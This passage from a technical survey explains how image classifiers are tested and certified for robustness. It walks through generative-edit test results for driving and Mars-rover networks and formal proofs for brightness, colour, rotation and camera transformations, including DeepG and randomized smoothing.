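Only the Mars seeds are original photographs. The researchers trained generative models to produce the seeds for the rover and driving tests. They did so for the rover because its recordings were too repetitive and too few of them showed an obstacle. In the driving tests, one generative model produced the pictures in the style of a simulator, and another edited them.

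| Rule | Edited feature | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Vehicle painted green | 39.7% |
| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Vehicle painted blue | 11.3% |
| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Vehicle replaced by a truck | 10.5% |
| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Vehicle replaced by a green truck | 25.5% |
| Accelerate at a green light if the lane is clear | Lighting | 19.2% |
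| Do not steer left in the leftmost lane | Lighting | 29.1% |
| Do not steer left in the leftmost lane | Traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| Do not steer left in the leftmost lane | Lighting and traffic-light pole | 51.3% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | Strong winds | 0% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | Sun glare | 0% |

Such a search is meant to find results like the one for green vehicles. A network that learned to accelerate at green traffic lights might react the same way to green paint. This guess would also fit the failures with teal, but nobody has tested it.

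Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes make the model more vulnerable, but the evidence is mixed. If lighting and the traffic-light pole caused failures independently, changing both would cause failures in about 48% of tests (1 − 0.709 × 0.733, the pass rates for each change alone), close to the 51.3% observed. A green truck caused fewer failures than green paint alone.

A search from broad to narrow features can miss a failure, as the dust-storm example shows. When the researchers instructed the editor only to change the weather, none of the 1,000 edited images caused a failure, mostly because the editor kept adding strong winds. If they had strictly dropped every feature without failures, the search would have ended there. They found the dust-storm failures because they still edited each kind of weather separately.

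Edits to the surface of Mars in the images also caused no failures, and background edits caused none under four of the seven driving rules. The overall failure rate of 16.3% excludes these cases, so it describes only features that had already caused failures. Finding no failures doesn't prove robustness, because even with none on 100 seed images, up to about 3% of similar images could still produce one (at 95% confidence).

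### One shift could explain seven results

The background results look different when we sort them by what each driving rule demands.

| Situation | Required output | Tests failed after background edits |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle close ahead | Do not accelerate | 0% |
| Red or yellow light | Decelerate | 0% |
| Green light, no vehicle close ahead | Accelerate | 63.7% |
| Rightmost lane | Do not steer right | 0% |
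| Vehicle close on the right | Do not steer right | 0% |
| Leftmost lane | Do not steer left | 90.3% |
| Vehicle close on the left | Do not steer left | 85.6% |

In every failure, the network brakes when the rule requires it to accelerate, or steers left when the rule forbids it. We would expect these seven results if unfamiliar scenery made the network brake and steer slightly left in every situation. The four zeros would then not be evidence of robustness, because the output could have moved just as far in the direction the rule allows.

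The size of the change also matters, because the driving rules set their limits at exactly 0. A steering output that moves from very slightly right to very slightly left counts the same as a sharp turn, so a 90% failure rate could come from dangerous changes or trivial ones. Reporting the average change in steering and acceleration alongside the failure rate would show which.

The model already obeys the rule on every seed image, so it would pass every test even if its output never changed. Detecting this excessive invariance requires edits that should change the output. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) inserts hazards into real driving scenes for this purpose. A vision-language model first checks whether a scene suits the hazard and rejects the scene if the right response would be ambiguous.

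### Counting failures before checking the precondition

A model that accelerates after an edit breaks the rule only if the edited image still meets the precondition. Mozumder and colleagues include this condition when they define a failure, but their algorithm for counting failures checks only the output. It assumes that the precondition still holds after an irrelevant feature is changed.

After editing, 93.4% of the images still met the precondition, according to separate classifiers or, for Mars, a vision-language model. The figure was 99.7% for Mars, 95.5% for the rover and 91.3% for driving. The lowest value was 71.4%, for changes to the density of trees under the green-light rule.

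Some of the apparent losses are mistakes by the classifiers. On unedited driving images that satisfied the preconditions, the same kind of classifier recognized only 94.8%, so 91.3% is not far below the best achievable score. Mozumder and colleagues also looked at low-scoring edited images and judged that the preconditions still held, though they give no count.

Even without the missing check, we can tell that the network fails on most of the valid background edits under the green-light rule. Of 1,000 edits, 637 led to failures, and the classifiers rejected 157 as invalid. If all 157 were among the failures, the failure rate on valid edits would be 480/843, or 57%. If none were, it would be 637/843, or 76%.

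Smaller failure rates are less reliable when many edits lose the precondition. Of the 1,000 truck edits, 105 led to failures, but 87 lost the precondition if the average for driving also holds for them. The true failure rate could then be anywhere from 2% to 11.5%. The dust storm's 2.4% is more reliable because almost no Mars edits lost the precondition. Running the existing classifiers before counting failures would narrow these ranges with little extra work.

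### New scenes instead of edited ones

Before SEFAR, Mozumder and colleagues tested the same driving network under the same seven rules with RBT4DNN, which generates whole scenes from a written precondition. They labelled existing images with the terms used in the rules and trained a diffusion model on those that satisfied a precondition. They then generated 1,000 new images per rule and repeated this ten times. The images matched their preconditions 91.9% of the time across 19 rules for three image collections, and 82.3% for driving.

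RBT4DNN can find failures that SEFAR excludes. Under the rule for red and yellow lights, the network often failed to slow down when the light was far away. SEFAR starts with images on which the network already obeys the rule, so it found no failures under this rule when it changed the background. But RBT4DNN's newly generated scenes have no originals to compare them with, so a tester cannot tell which feature caused a failure.

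In each of ten cases where more than 10% of the tests failed, several researchers checked 30 of the failed images. They report false-positive rates below 11.5%, measured as a share of all tests rather than of failures. Under the green-light rule, 11.3% of the tests failed, and all 30 images they checked showed a vehicle within 10 metres ahead, which the precondition forbids. All of the failures recorded under this rule may therefore have come from invalid images. After the researchers removed images with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead from the generator's training data, one of 1,000 tests failed, and that image also violated the precondition.

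RBT4DNN thus found no confirmed failures under a rule for which SEFAR reports failures on most background edits. The most likely reason is that RBT4DNN's generator learned to imitate the simulator the network was trained in, while SEFAR's editor adds scenery from outside it. SEFAR's result is more relevant for a network that has to work outside the simulator, provided the network is reacting to the scenery and not to traces of the editing.

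### The change or the editor

In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) tested for such traces by having the image editor reproduce each photograph without changing it. Their method describes a photograph in words, has a language model change one element of the description, and edits the photograph to match. They used 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to be prone to relying on an object's surroundings.

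| Model | Original photographs | Reproduced without changes | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 48.3% |

Accuracy hardly changed on the reproductions, so passing a photograph through the editor did no harm by itself. Newly painted objects may still look less natural than reproduced ones. The original label may also no longer fit some edited images. Fifteen people judged 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95%, and the remaining 5% could account for much of a drop of four to eight points. These classifiers are now old, but testing on reproductions is still a useful control, and SEFAR's published results include no equivalent.

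Pictures that a model generates from scratch can be harder to classify than photographs, even before anyone adds snow or fog. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) found that a ResNet-50 correctly classified 68% of ordinary generated pictures of ImageNet objects, and 74% after they adapted the generator to ImageNet. They therefore use the generated picture without snow or fog as the baseline for measuring robustness.

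Their benchmark also restores something that written instructions lack, a parameter for the strength of the change. For each class and each of 14 changes of weather or style, they train a small set of extra weights for the diffusion model and add them with a factor s:

θ* = θ + s × θ_shift

θ stands for the model's original weights, and raising s turns light snowfall into deep snow. The failure point of an image is the smallest s at which the classifier gets it wrong. In tests of more than 40 classifiers, the ranking changed with the kind and the strength of the shift, so a comparison at a single strength can favour the wrong model.

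Strong shifts sometimes destroy the object, so Dünkel and colleagues filter the pictures. Their filter removes 88% of the pictures that no longer show the right class, along with 12% of those that still do. An earlier filter based on CLIP, a vision-language model, removed 90% of the bad pictures but also 36% of the good ones. Many of those good pictures were hard to classify, so removing them made the classifiers look more robust than they were.

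A placebo edit is a stricter control than a reproduction. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) compares images that a classifier gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with images it gets right by a wide margin, to find irrelevant features that influence it. A vision-language model describes both groups, and statistical tests identify the differences. To test whether a forest background matters, for example, one would compare the effect of adding a forest with the effect of a placebo edit that swaps one ordinary background for another.

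The placebo matters because almost any large edit will change a score chosen for being extreme. SEFAR has a similar problem because all its seed images pass, so any change in the result is a failure. Replacing a grey car with another grey car would show how much of the 39.7% for green vehicles is due to the edit itself rather than the colour.

### Edits that change more than the instruction asked

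*Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) found that Qwen-Image-Edit, the family of editors that SEFAR uses, tends to alter parts of a picture that the instruction does not mention. It changed a fox in one example and a woman's appearance in another. Such editors also sometimes change the viewpoint, which is worse for a rule about distance because it can move a vehicle from 9 metres away to 11.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), an editor meant to add a stop sign also warped the scene and deleted parked cars. In SEFAR's results, a failure caused by such a side effect could look as if the requested feature caused it. The vision-language model is asked about that feature, so if a parked car vanishes during a colour change, the model's description may mention only the colour. Similar failure rates across many unrelated features would be a warning sign of this problem.

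*Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) measures an edit's side effects by outlining the object that should change and comparing the pixels outside the outline. *AutoMT* (2025), which matches driving scenes with suitable test rules, prevents many side effects by limiting the region the editor may repaint. Neither method is perfect when an edit turns a car into a truck, because the truck also casts a larger shadow on the road around it.

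Looking at the edited pictures is still the most reliable check. For *SparseWAM* (2026), two people inspected every edited driving scene to check that the edit was complete, that the road, the other traffic and the viewpoint had not changed, and that the picture looked real. With 1,000 edits per feature, this is a lot of work, so a tester may have to inspect only the failures. Inspection matters most when a program keeps adjusting the edits until the model fails, as in attack research.

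### What the generator associates with a word

An image-editing model can follow an instruction and still add things that its training data associate with it. When Prabhu and colleagues asked for a lifeguard instead of a woman, the model also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. Turning people into athletes changed their apparent race. If a classifier then fails, the results list "lifeguard" as the cause, although the change in build or gender may have been responsible. This bias is hard to spot in a failure rate because it affects every edit with the same instruction in the same way. A tester can make the suspected extra change on its own, for example by asking for a muscular woman who is not a lifeguard.

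Biases can also hide failures, as the strong winds on Mars did. The sign of this is a lack of variety in the edited images, so it helps to count how often each kind of weather, vehicle or background appears in them, including the images that the model handled correctly.

### Features that were not irrelevant

The expert who draws up the feature trees can also be wrong. Mozumder and colleagues give the example of a rule against passing a stopped school bus. If the tree lists vehicle type as irrelevant, the editor may turn the bus into a sedan, and the rule no longer applies. The test then counts it as a failure when a model correctly passes the sedan. Such failures would cluster under "sedan" and look like a real finding, like the one about green vehicles. The share of edits that keep the precondition would fall to almost zero for this feature, which would reveal the mistake.

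Less obvious cases can get through. The rule for the leftmost lane applies only outside intersections, but SEFAR's suspects for it include the traffic-light pole, which normally stands at an intersection. Adding a pole may leave the lane markings unchanged but make it unclear whether the rule applies. *LANCE* contains a similar case, in which an edit turned a typewriter into a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar".

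Whether an edit to a medical image is irrelevant depends on the labels a classifier can choose from. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) used an image editor to add a small calcified granuloma, a lump of scar tissue, to normal chest X-rays. A classifier that labeled X-rays as normal or pneumonia then gave more false alarms. The alarms are wrong because the lump is not pneumonia, but the X-ray is no longer entirely normal either, so neither label fits it well.

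## Proving robustness by bounding the transformation's parameters

For changes with a formula, such as brightening or rotation, a proof can cover every setting, including those a search would miss. The proof treats the transformation parameter, rather than each pixel value, as the unknown and bounds the model's scores over the parameter's whole range. If the lower bound on the score margin is above zero across that range, the label cannot change within it.

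### Two pixels and one offset

Take an image with just two pixels, 0.6 and 0.2, and a classifier whose score is 2 times the first minus 3 times the second. A positive score means "van". The original image scores 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. Adding a brightness offset b to both pixels gives

2(0.6 + b) − 3(0.2 + b) = 0.6 − b

The score stays positive for every b below 0.6, if we ignore for now that a pixel cannot exceed 1.

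A pixel-level proof instead lets each pixel change independently by up to some amount e. In the worst case, the first pixel gets darker and the second gets brighter:

2(0.6 − e) − 3(0.2 + e) = 0.6 − 5e

This is positive only for e below 0.12, a fifth of the true range. The two effects partly cancel under a shared offset but add up under independent changes. A real photograph has many more values, so the gap can be much wider.

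### Splitting the range

A real network has too many non-linear steps for anyone to simplify its score like this. Most of these steps are ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. A verifier, the program that carries out the proof, instead computes bounds on every intermediate value, layer by layer.

Interval bounds, the crudest kind, record only the lowest and highest possible value of each number, so they ignore the fact that both pixels share the same b. For offsets from 0 to 0.3, the first pixel lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and the second between 0.2 and 0.5, so the lower bound on the score is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.3. The proof fails, although the true score never drops below 0.3.

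Splitting the range into three pieces rescues it:

- b from 0 to 0.1: 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.3
- b from 0.1 to 0.2: 2 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.2
- b from 0.2 to 0.3: 2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.1

All three bounds are positive, so together they prove robustness over the whole range. With pieces of width w, the verifier can prove robustness for any offset below 0.6 − 2w, which is 0.4 for pieces of width 0.1 and 0.58 for pieces of width 0.01. It must run once for each piece.

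Better verifiers use linear bounds, which enclose each value between two straight lines in b. Here the bounds are exact without splitting, because 0.6 + b and 0.2 + b are straight lines. When a value follows a curve instead, the bounds leave a gap, which splitting narrows.

### Colour and lighting as extra layers

In 2019, Mohapatra and colleagues built Semantify-NN, which adds the transformation's formula to the front of the network as extra layers. The combined network takes the transformation's parameters as input, and the photograph is fixed inside it. An existing verifier for pixel changes can then check this network with one or two unknowns instead of thousands.

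For a brightness offset b and a contrast change c, the added layer turns each pixel value x into

min(max((1 + c)x + b, 0), 1)

Two ReLUs can express the clipping to between 0 and 1. Clipping matters even with two pixels. At b = 0.4, the first pixel reaches 1 and stops rising while the second continues, so the score then falls three times as fast and reaches zero at about b = 0.47 instead of 0.6.

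Colour changes can also be expressed as ReLU layers, because the red, green and blue values are piecewise linear functions of the hue. Whole-pixel shifts and square patches that cover part of the image need no layers, because there are finitely many and the program can try each one.

Mohapatra and colleagues tested small convolutional networks and fully connected networks of up to six layers with 2,048 neurons each. The images came from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The table shows the average change they could certify on 200 test images and the smallest change at which a grid search found an error.

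| Change | Images | Converted to pixel distance | Added layers | Added layers and splitting | Error found at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness (scale 0 to 1) | CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| Lightness (scale 0 to 1) | GTSRB | 0.003 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Saturation (scale 0 to 1) | CIFAR-10 | 0.003 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Hue | CIFAR-10 | 0.4° | 24° | 108° | 118° |
| Hue | GTSRB | 0.9° | 46° | 139° | 143° |

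The proof gives a lower limit on the true range and the search gives an upper limit. After splitting, the two limits are close for these networks.

Mohapatra and colleagues claim a further gain of 100 to 300% from splitting, on top of the two to three orders of magnitude mentioned earlier. The published colour results show a little less than that from the layers alone, with gains of 40 to 110 times, and 46 to about 570 times with splitting. The baseline was also weak, because it allowed every pixel the same change. A version that gave each pixel its own limit did about two to nine times better, and the added layers beat that version by a factor of 8 to 47.

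The hue result for traffic signs also shows why people have to check the range first, since a shift of 139° turns a red border green.

### Why rotation is harder

To rotate a digital image, a program computes where each pixel of the new image came from in the old one. That point usually falls between pixels, so the program has to interpolate. The standard method, bilinear interpolation, averages the four surrounding pixels and gives the nearer ones more weight. If black is 0 and white is 1, and the point lies a quarter of the way from a black column to a white one, the new pixel gets the value 0.25.

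As the angle grows, the source point moves along an arc through the old image, and the new pixel brightens and darkens as the point crosses light and dark areas. In an image 224 pixels wide, a pixel at the middle of one side is 112 pixels from the centre, so its source point moves about 2 pixels for every degree. In a 28-pixel MNIST digit, the equivalent source point moves about a quarter of a pixel. The curve that the bounds must follow therefore gets more complicated as images get larger.

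Semantify-NN's bounds on rotation were so loose that, without splitting the range of angles, it certified less than 0.01° on CIFAR-10. Useful ranges would have needed around 40,000 pieces. To reduce the computation, Mohapatra and colleagues computed each neuron's range separately for every small piece, merged those ranges, and then constructed the linear bounds only once. With 100 pieces in every half degree, they certified an average of 43° to 46° on MNIST, where the search found errors at 46° to 51°. On two CIFAR-10 networks they certified only 11° and 15°, while the search found errors at 31° and 38°.

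They also proved that some splitting is unavoidable. If a verifier of this kind proves a network robust on a set of images in a single pass, it also proves the network robust on every blend of those images. But a blend of a digit's rotated copies can look like a different digit. If the network labels that blend correctly, the verifier cannot prove the network robust in a single pass, even if the network labels every rotated copy correctly.

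### Lines above and below each pixel

Semantify-NN bounds each operation in the rotation formula separately, and the error in these bounds accumulates from one operation to the next. DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, treats the whole calculation from angle to pixel value as one function. For every pixel, it computes one straight line below this function and one above it.

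Their worked example follows a single pixel of an MNIST digit as the angle φ goes from 0 to π/4 radians (45°).

1. The program samples five angles, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and computes the pixel's value at each: 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. It then finds the line that stays at or below all five points while lying as close to them as possible on average. The result is 1.07 − 0.9φ.
2. This line may be wrong between the samples. At φ = 0 it gives 1.07, which is brighter than any pixel can be. So the program computes how far the line can rise above the true curve anywhere in the range. It uses a Lipschitz constant, here a limit on how fast the gap between line and curve can change with the angle. Within a short interval, the gap cannot exceed its value at the midpoint plus this constant times half the interval's width. The program keeps dividing the interval with the highest limit until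 the answer is accurate to within a chosen tolerance, here 0.02. The gap comes out at 0.08.
3. Lowering the line by 0.08 plus the tolerance of 0.02 gives 0.97 − 0.9φ, which is below the true curve at every angle.

The upper line works the same way. DeepG then passes both lines for every pixel to a network verifier, which tries to prove that the label stays the same.

Balunović and colleagues compared this with interval bounds on about 100 images per collection. They trained the networks with transformed images and against small pixel changes. For shifts of up to 2 pixels, this raised the share of images they could certify from 12% with ordinary training to 77%. The percentages in the table are higher than certified accuracy would be, because they leave out images that the network misclassified before any alteration.

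| Images | Change | Error found in 100 random draws | Certified, interval bounds | Certified, DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation up to 30° | 0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | Shift up to 2 pixels in each direction | 1.0% | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | Scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 2° and shear up to 2% | 5.6% | 0% | 54.2% |

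In the third row, random search found no errors, but DeepG could certify only a third of the images. The other two thirds are undecided, because we can't tell from a failed proof whether the network has rare failures that 100 draws missed or the bounds are too loose.

DeepG also worked on two larger CIFAR-10 networks for rotations of up to 2°. On ResNet-Tiny, with 312,000 neurons, it certified 91% of the correctly classified images, taking an average of 528 seconds per image. On a ResNet-18 with 558,000 neurons, it certified 82% and took 1,652 seconds per image, but that network classified only 40% of unaltered images correctly.

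### From minutes to seconds

Most progress since then has been in speed. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, redesigned DeepG for graphics processors and called the new version Super-DeepG. It finds the same lines with direct formulas instead of a general optimization program, and checks a fixed grid of small intervals all at once instead of dividing them one by one. The certified figures below are shares of all test images.

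| Images | Rotation | Correct on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 211 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 | 7.6 |
| TinyImageNet | up to 5° | 59% | 18% | does not scale | 3.7 |

Part of the 526-fold speedup on MNIST comes from the hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor, and more slowly than in its original publication, but the practical change is still large. Using fewer samples per pixel further reduced the CIFAR-10 time to 1.9 seconds without losing any certificates.

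The time saved can be used to split the range of angles into narrower pieces. On MNIST, straight lines certified 86% of the images with 6° pieces and 98% with 1° pieces, which is every image the network had classified correctly. A 2024 method by Batten, Zheng and colleagues fits each pixel's curve with bent lines made of several straight segments. It certified 91% with 6° pieces, but it took about 28 seconds per image and certified fewer images than straight lines did with 1° pieces.

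Splitting cannot fully replace good bounds. FGV, an earlier tool for graphics processors, relies on interval bounds and extremely narrow pieces. Cohen and colleagues ran it on the CIFAR-10 network in the table, splitting the 20° range into a million pieces of 0.00002° each, and it certified 23% of the images. With ten million pieces, it took 443 seconds per image and certified no more images. FGV does much better on networks trained specifically for it. On one of these, FGV and Super-DeepG both certified 63% of CIFAR-10 images, taking about a second per image.

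The method starts to perform poorly on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The network classifies 59% of the images correctly, and the method proves robustness to a tilt of just 5° for fewer than a third of those.

### Moving the camera

Rotating a picture in its own plane corresponds to a camera rolling about its line of sight. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a camera that turns or moves in other ways. A homography is the formula that links two views of the same flat surface, such as a traffic sign, a road marking or a runway. It divides by the distance to each point, which makes far parts of the surface look smaller. The steps are much the same as in DeepG, with the homography replacing the rotation formula.

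The formula assumes a flat scene in which nothing hides anything else. If the camera only turns on the spot, the formula holds for scenes of any shape, because turning reveals nothing new behind objects. The formula does not cover a camera that moves around a parked van.

The certified shares are low. When the camera rolled by up to 5°, Durand and colleagues certified 61% of cases on MNIST and 69% on CIFAR-10. When it turned sideways by up to 5°, they certified 25% and 7%. On the traffic signs, they certified nothing for any of six kinds of movement. Verification there took nearly 90 minutes on average, and 178 runs timed out. They also tested a classifier, trained without robustness methods, that reports whether a runway is visible. They certified 16% of its images for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

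Durand and colleagues interpret these figures as weaknesses of the networks, which is plausible, but the proofs don't establish it. Their verifier checks the network exactly, but the set of images enclosed by the lines includes some that no camera could take. On MNIST, the certified share for sideways turns fell from 76% at 1° to 25% at 5° and 0% at 10°. Durand and colleagues mention splitting the range as the usual remedy, and Super-DeepG's results suggest that this could recover some of the loss. Searching for real views that the network misclassifies would show how much of the remaining loss comes from the network itself.

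### Networks of practical size

None of the proofs described so far covers a network for full-size ImageNet photographs. To reach that scale, other tools treat the network as a black box whose score margin depends on a few transformation parameters, instead of computing bounds layer by layer. They evaluate the margin at chosen settings and use a limit on how fast it can change to bound it between those settings. GeoRobust, described in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, uses this method to search for the worst combination of several transformations.

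Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation*, report results on the largest networks so far. Their tool, H²V, handled ImageNet networks from ResNet34 to ResNet152, vision transformers, and video classifiers. It runs a single winding curve through the space of the transformation's parameters, so it can search along that curve instead of over several parameters at once.

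DeepG calculates its limit on steepness from the rotation formula, so the limit is certain to hold. H²V's limit is its weak point, because H²V estimates it from the points evaluated so far and refines it as the search goes on. If the margin drops sharply between those points, the estimate may be too low, and H²V may report that a network is robust when it is not. Zhang and colleagues identify conditions under which this cannot happen, and outside those conditions they found no wrong result on two collections of benchmark problems. That is good evidence, but a result outside the conditions is not a certificate as defined here, which is why Cohen and colleagues leave H²V out of their comparison. Randomized smoothing also works on large networks and does give certificates.

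### Several changes at once

Each additional parameter multiplies the computation. Super-DeepG divides the range of every parameter into N intervals, giving N^d cells for d parameters. With N = 250, two parameters need 62,500 cells and three need about 15.6 million, for every pixel and every piece of the range. Cohen and colleagues report results for at most two parameters, shifts of up to one pixel in each direction on MNIST.

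Combining transformations also multiplies the verifier's runs. The van requirement combines tilts of up to 10° either way with brightness offsets from −0.1 to 0.1. Splitting these ranges into pieces of 1° and 0.02 gives 20 × 10 = 200 combinations per photograph, or a million for all 5,000. If ten brightness pieces took ten times as long as the rotations alone, a small network on CIFAR-10 images would need 19 seconds per image, or about 26 hours for 5,000 images. That is feasible, but the van photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072.

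Each moving object in a scene adds its own parameters, so five cars that can each shift in two directions give ten. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) considers images in which several objects each undergo their own transformations.

### Only what the formula contains

A certificate for rotation covers the images that the rotation formula produces, so the result depends on how the formula interpolates and how it fills the empty corners. For sideways camera turns of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of cases when they filled the gaps with black, and 42% when they repeated or mirrored the edge of the picture.

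A proof for every brightness offset does not cover the shadow that sunlight casts on one side of the van. An engineer who can write a formula for that shadow can add it as another layer with its own parameters, but nobody has such a formula for snow on the roof or a different model of van.

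## Proving robustness by random sampling of transformations

Layer-by-layer bounds become too loose or too slow to compute on large networks. Randomized smoothing scales better because it only counts the network's predictions on many randomly altered copies of an image. If one label is the most common by a wide enough margin, it must also be the most common for every image within a distance of the original that we can calculate.

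### A vote over noisy pixels

The original method adds a separate random number to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. An ordinary network, the base classifier, labels each noisy copy, and the smoothed classifier outputs the most frequent label. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if p_A is above one half, the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within an L2 distance of

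radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the bell curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.95) ≈ 1.645.

With σ = 0.5 and 95% of the votes, the radius is 0.82. On the van photograph, that covers a uniform brightness shift of about half a grey level. The copy brightened by 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, is 38.8 away from the original. Covering it with the same share of votes would take noise with a standard deviation of 23.6, and neither a person nor a network could recognize the van under that much noise.

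### A vote over random brightness offsets

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certification of Semantic Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, added the noise to the transformation parameter instead of the pixels. For brightness, each copy gets one random offset, added to all 150,528 values. The copies are lighter and darker photographs of the same van, and a network can learn to classify them well.

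If p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most frequent labels, the smoothed label stays the same for every offset smaller than

radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Suppose σ is 0.3, and the base classifier labels 95% of the copies "van" and 5% "bus". The radius is then 0.15 × (1.645 + 1.645), or about 0.49. This is a pixel distance of 388 × 0.49, or about 190, while the best Lipschitz networks work with a radius of 1. The certificate can reach so far because it covers only a line of brighter and darker images, whereas a pixel certificate covers a ball in 150,528 dimensions.

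We can see where the formula comes from by imagining the least favourable base classifier. It answers "van" for every offset below 0.49 and "bus" for every offset above it. Since 0.49 is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, it says "van" for 95% of the random offsets. If someone brightens the photograph by b before the vote, the whole bell curve of offsets moves up by b, and the share of "van" votes falls to

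Φ(1.645 − b/0.3)

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no other classifier that starts with 95% of the votes can lose them faster. "Van" therefore still gets at least 90% of the votes after brightening by 0.1, and at least 74% after brightening by 0.3. Its guaranteed share falls to 50% at 0.49.

### When two changes combine into one

This argument needs the copies of the brightened photograph to be copies of the original with larger offsets. In the notation used earlier, where f(x, e) is image x after a change of strength e, there must be a single combined parameter e″ for any two parameters e and e′, such that

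f(f(x, e), e′) = f(x, e″)

In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) call such a transformation resolvable if the combined parameter also depends smoothly and reversibly on e′. In the simplest case, the parameters add up, as when someone brightens a picture by 0.1 and then by 0.2. The Gaussian formula above applies directly to this case.

Whole-pixel shifts also add up if the program fills the gap at the edge with a mirrored strip of the image rather than with black. Applying two Gaussian blurs in a row is the same as applying one whose squared radius is the sum of theirs. Since blur can't be negative, Li and colleagues could use other noise distributions for it, and they certified larger blurs on average with exponential noise than with uniform or one-sided Gaussian noise of the same variance.

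Brightness and contrast together are resolvable, but their parameters don't simply add. Suppose each change first adds an offset b and then multiplies the result by eᵏ. A second change with parameters b′ and k′ gives

e^(k + k′) × (x + b + e^(−k) × b′)

The first contrast change rescales the second offset, so Li and colleagues calculate how low the winning label's share of votes could fall if the brightness noise had the rescaled spread. They then apply the Gaussian argument to that lower share.

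Clipping breaks the rule even for brightness. If a pixel starts at 0.8, adding 0.4 and clipping gives 1, and subtracting 0.4 then gives 0.6 instead of 0.8. Li and colleagues leave clipping out of their brightness and contrast tests, so some of their brightened images contain values above 1, which an ordinary image file cannot store. The certificate still holds for real files at offsets where no pixel passes 0 or 1, but for offsets up to 0.49 in both directions, that requires every pixel value to lie between 0.49 and 0.51.

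The vote works with any random change. For example, *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) takes the vote over synthesized views of radar images. But this kind of certificate also needs a rule for combining two changes.

### Rotation and scaling

Rotation fails the test because the program has to interpolate pixel values each time it turns an image, so two turns of 15° give a slightly different picture from one turn of 30°. Fischer and colleagues treat this difference as pixel noise of limited size. They take a vote over random angles, and the classifier used at each angle is itself smoothed, with a certificate against pixel noise of that size. Every random angle therefore requires its own vote over noisy copies of the rotated image.

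The weak point of this method was its limit on the interpolation error. Fischer and colleagues estimated this limit from sample images and randomly chosen angles, which gives a guarantee against random rotations. Covering an attacker who picks the worst angle takes more computation, because the limit must be calculated over small intervals. In the first version of their paper, they reported certificates for rotations of up to 30° on 28% of ImageNet images. According to Li and colleagues, the published version reached 16%, and only for random rotations.

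Li and colleagues cover the whole path of rotated images with small balls in pixel space instead of randomizing the angle. Brightness is the simplest example. For the van photograph, offsets from −0.1 to 0.1 trace a straight line of length 77.6 through the space of images. If the tester can certify an L2 radius of 1 around 39 evenly spaced points along it, with the same label each time, the balls cover the whole line. This would also solve the clipping problem, because clipping never moves two images farther apart.

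The path of a rotating image is curved, so the program first has to work out how far apart its points can be:

1. It divides the range of angles evenly into N sample angles and rotates the image to each of them.
2. Between each pair of neighbouring sample angles, it tries n finer angles and measures the pixel distance to the nearer of the two samples.
3. A Lipschitz constant, calculated from the image, limits how much the squared distance can change between the finer angles. This gives an upper limit M on the distance from any rotated image in the range to its nearest sample.
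4. At each sample angle, the smoothed classifier votes over copies with pixel noise, which gives a certified L2 radius. If every vote has the same winner and every radius is larger than M, the certificate covers all the angles.

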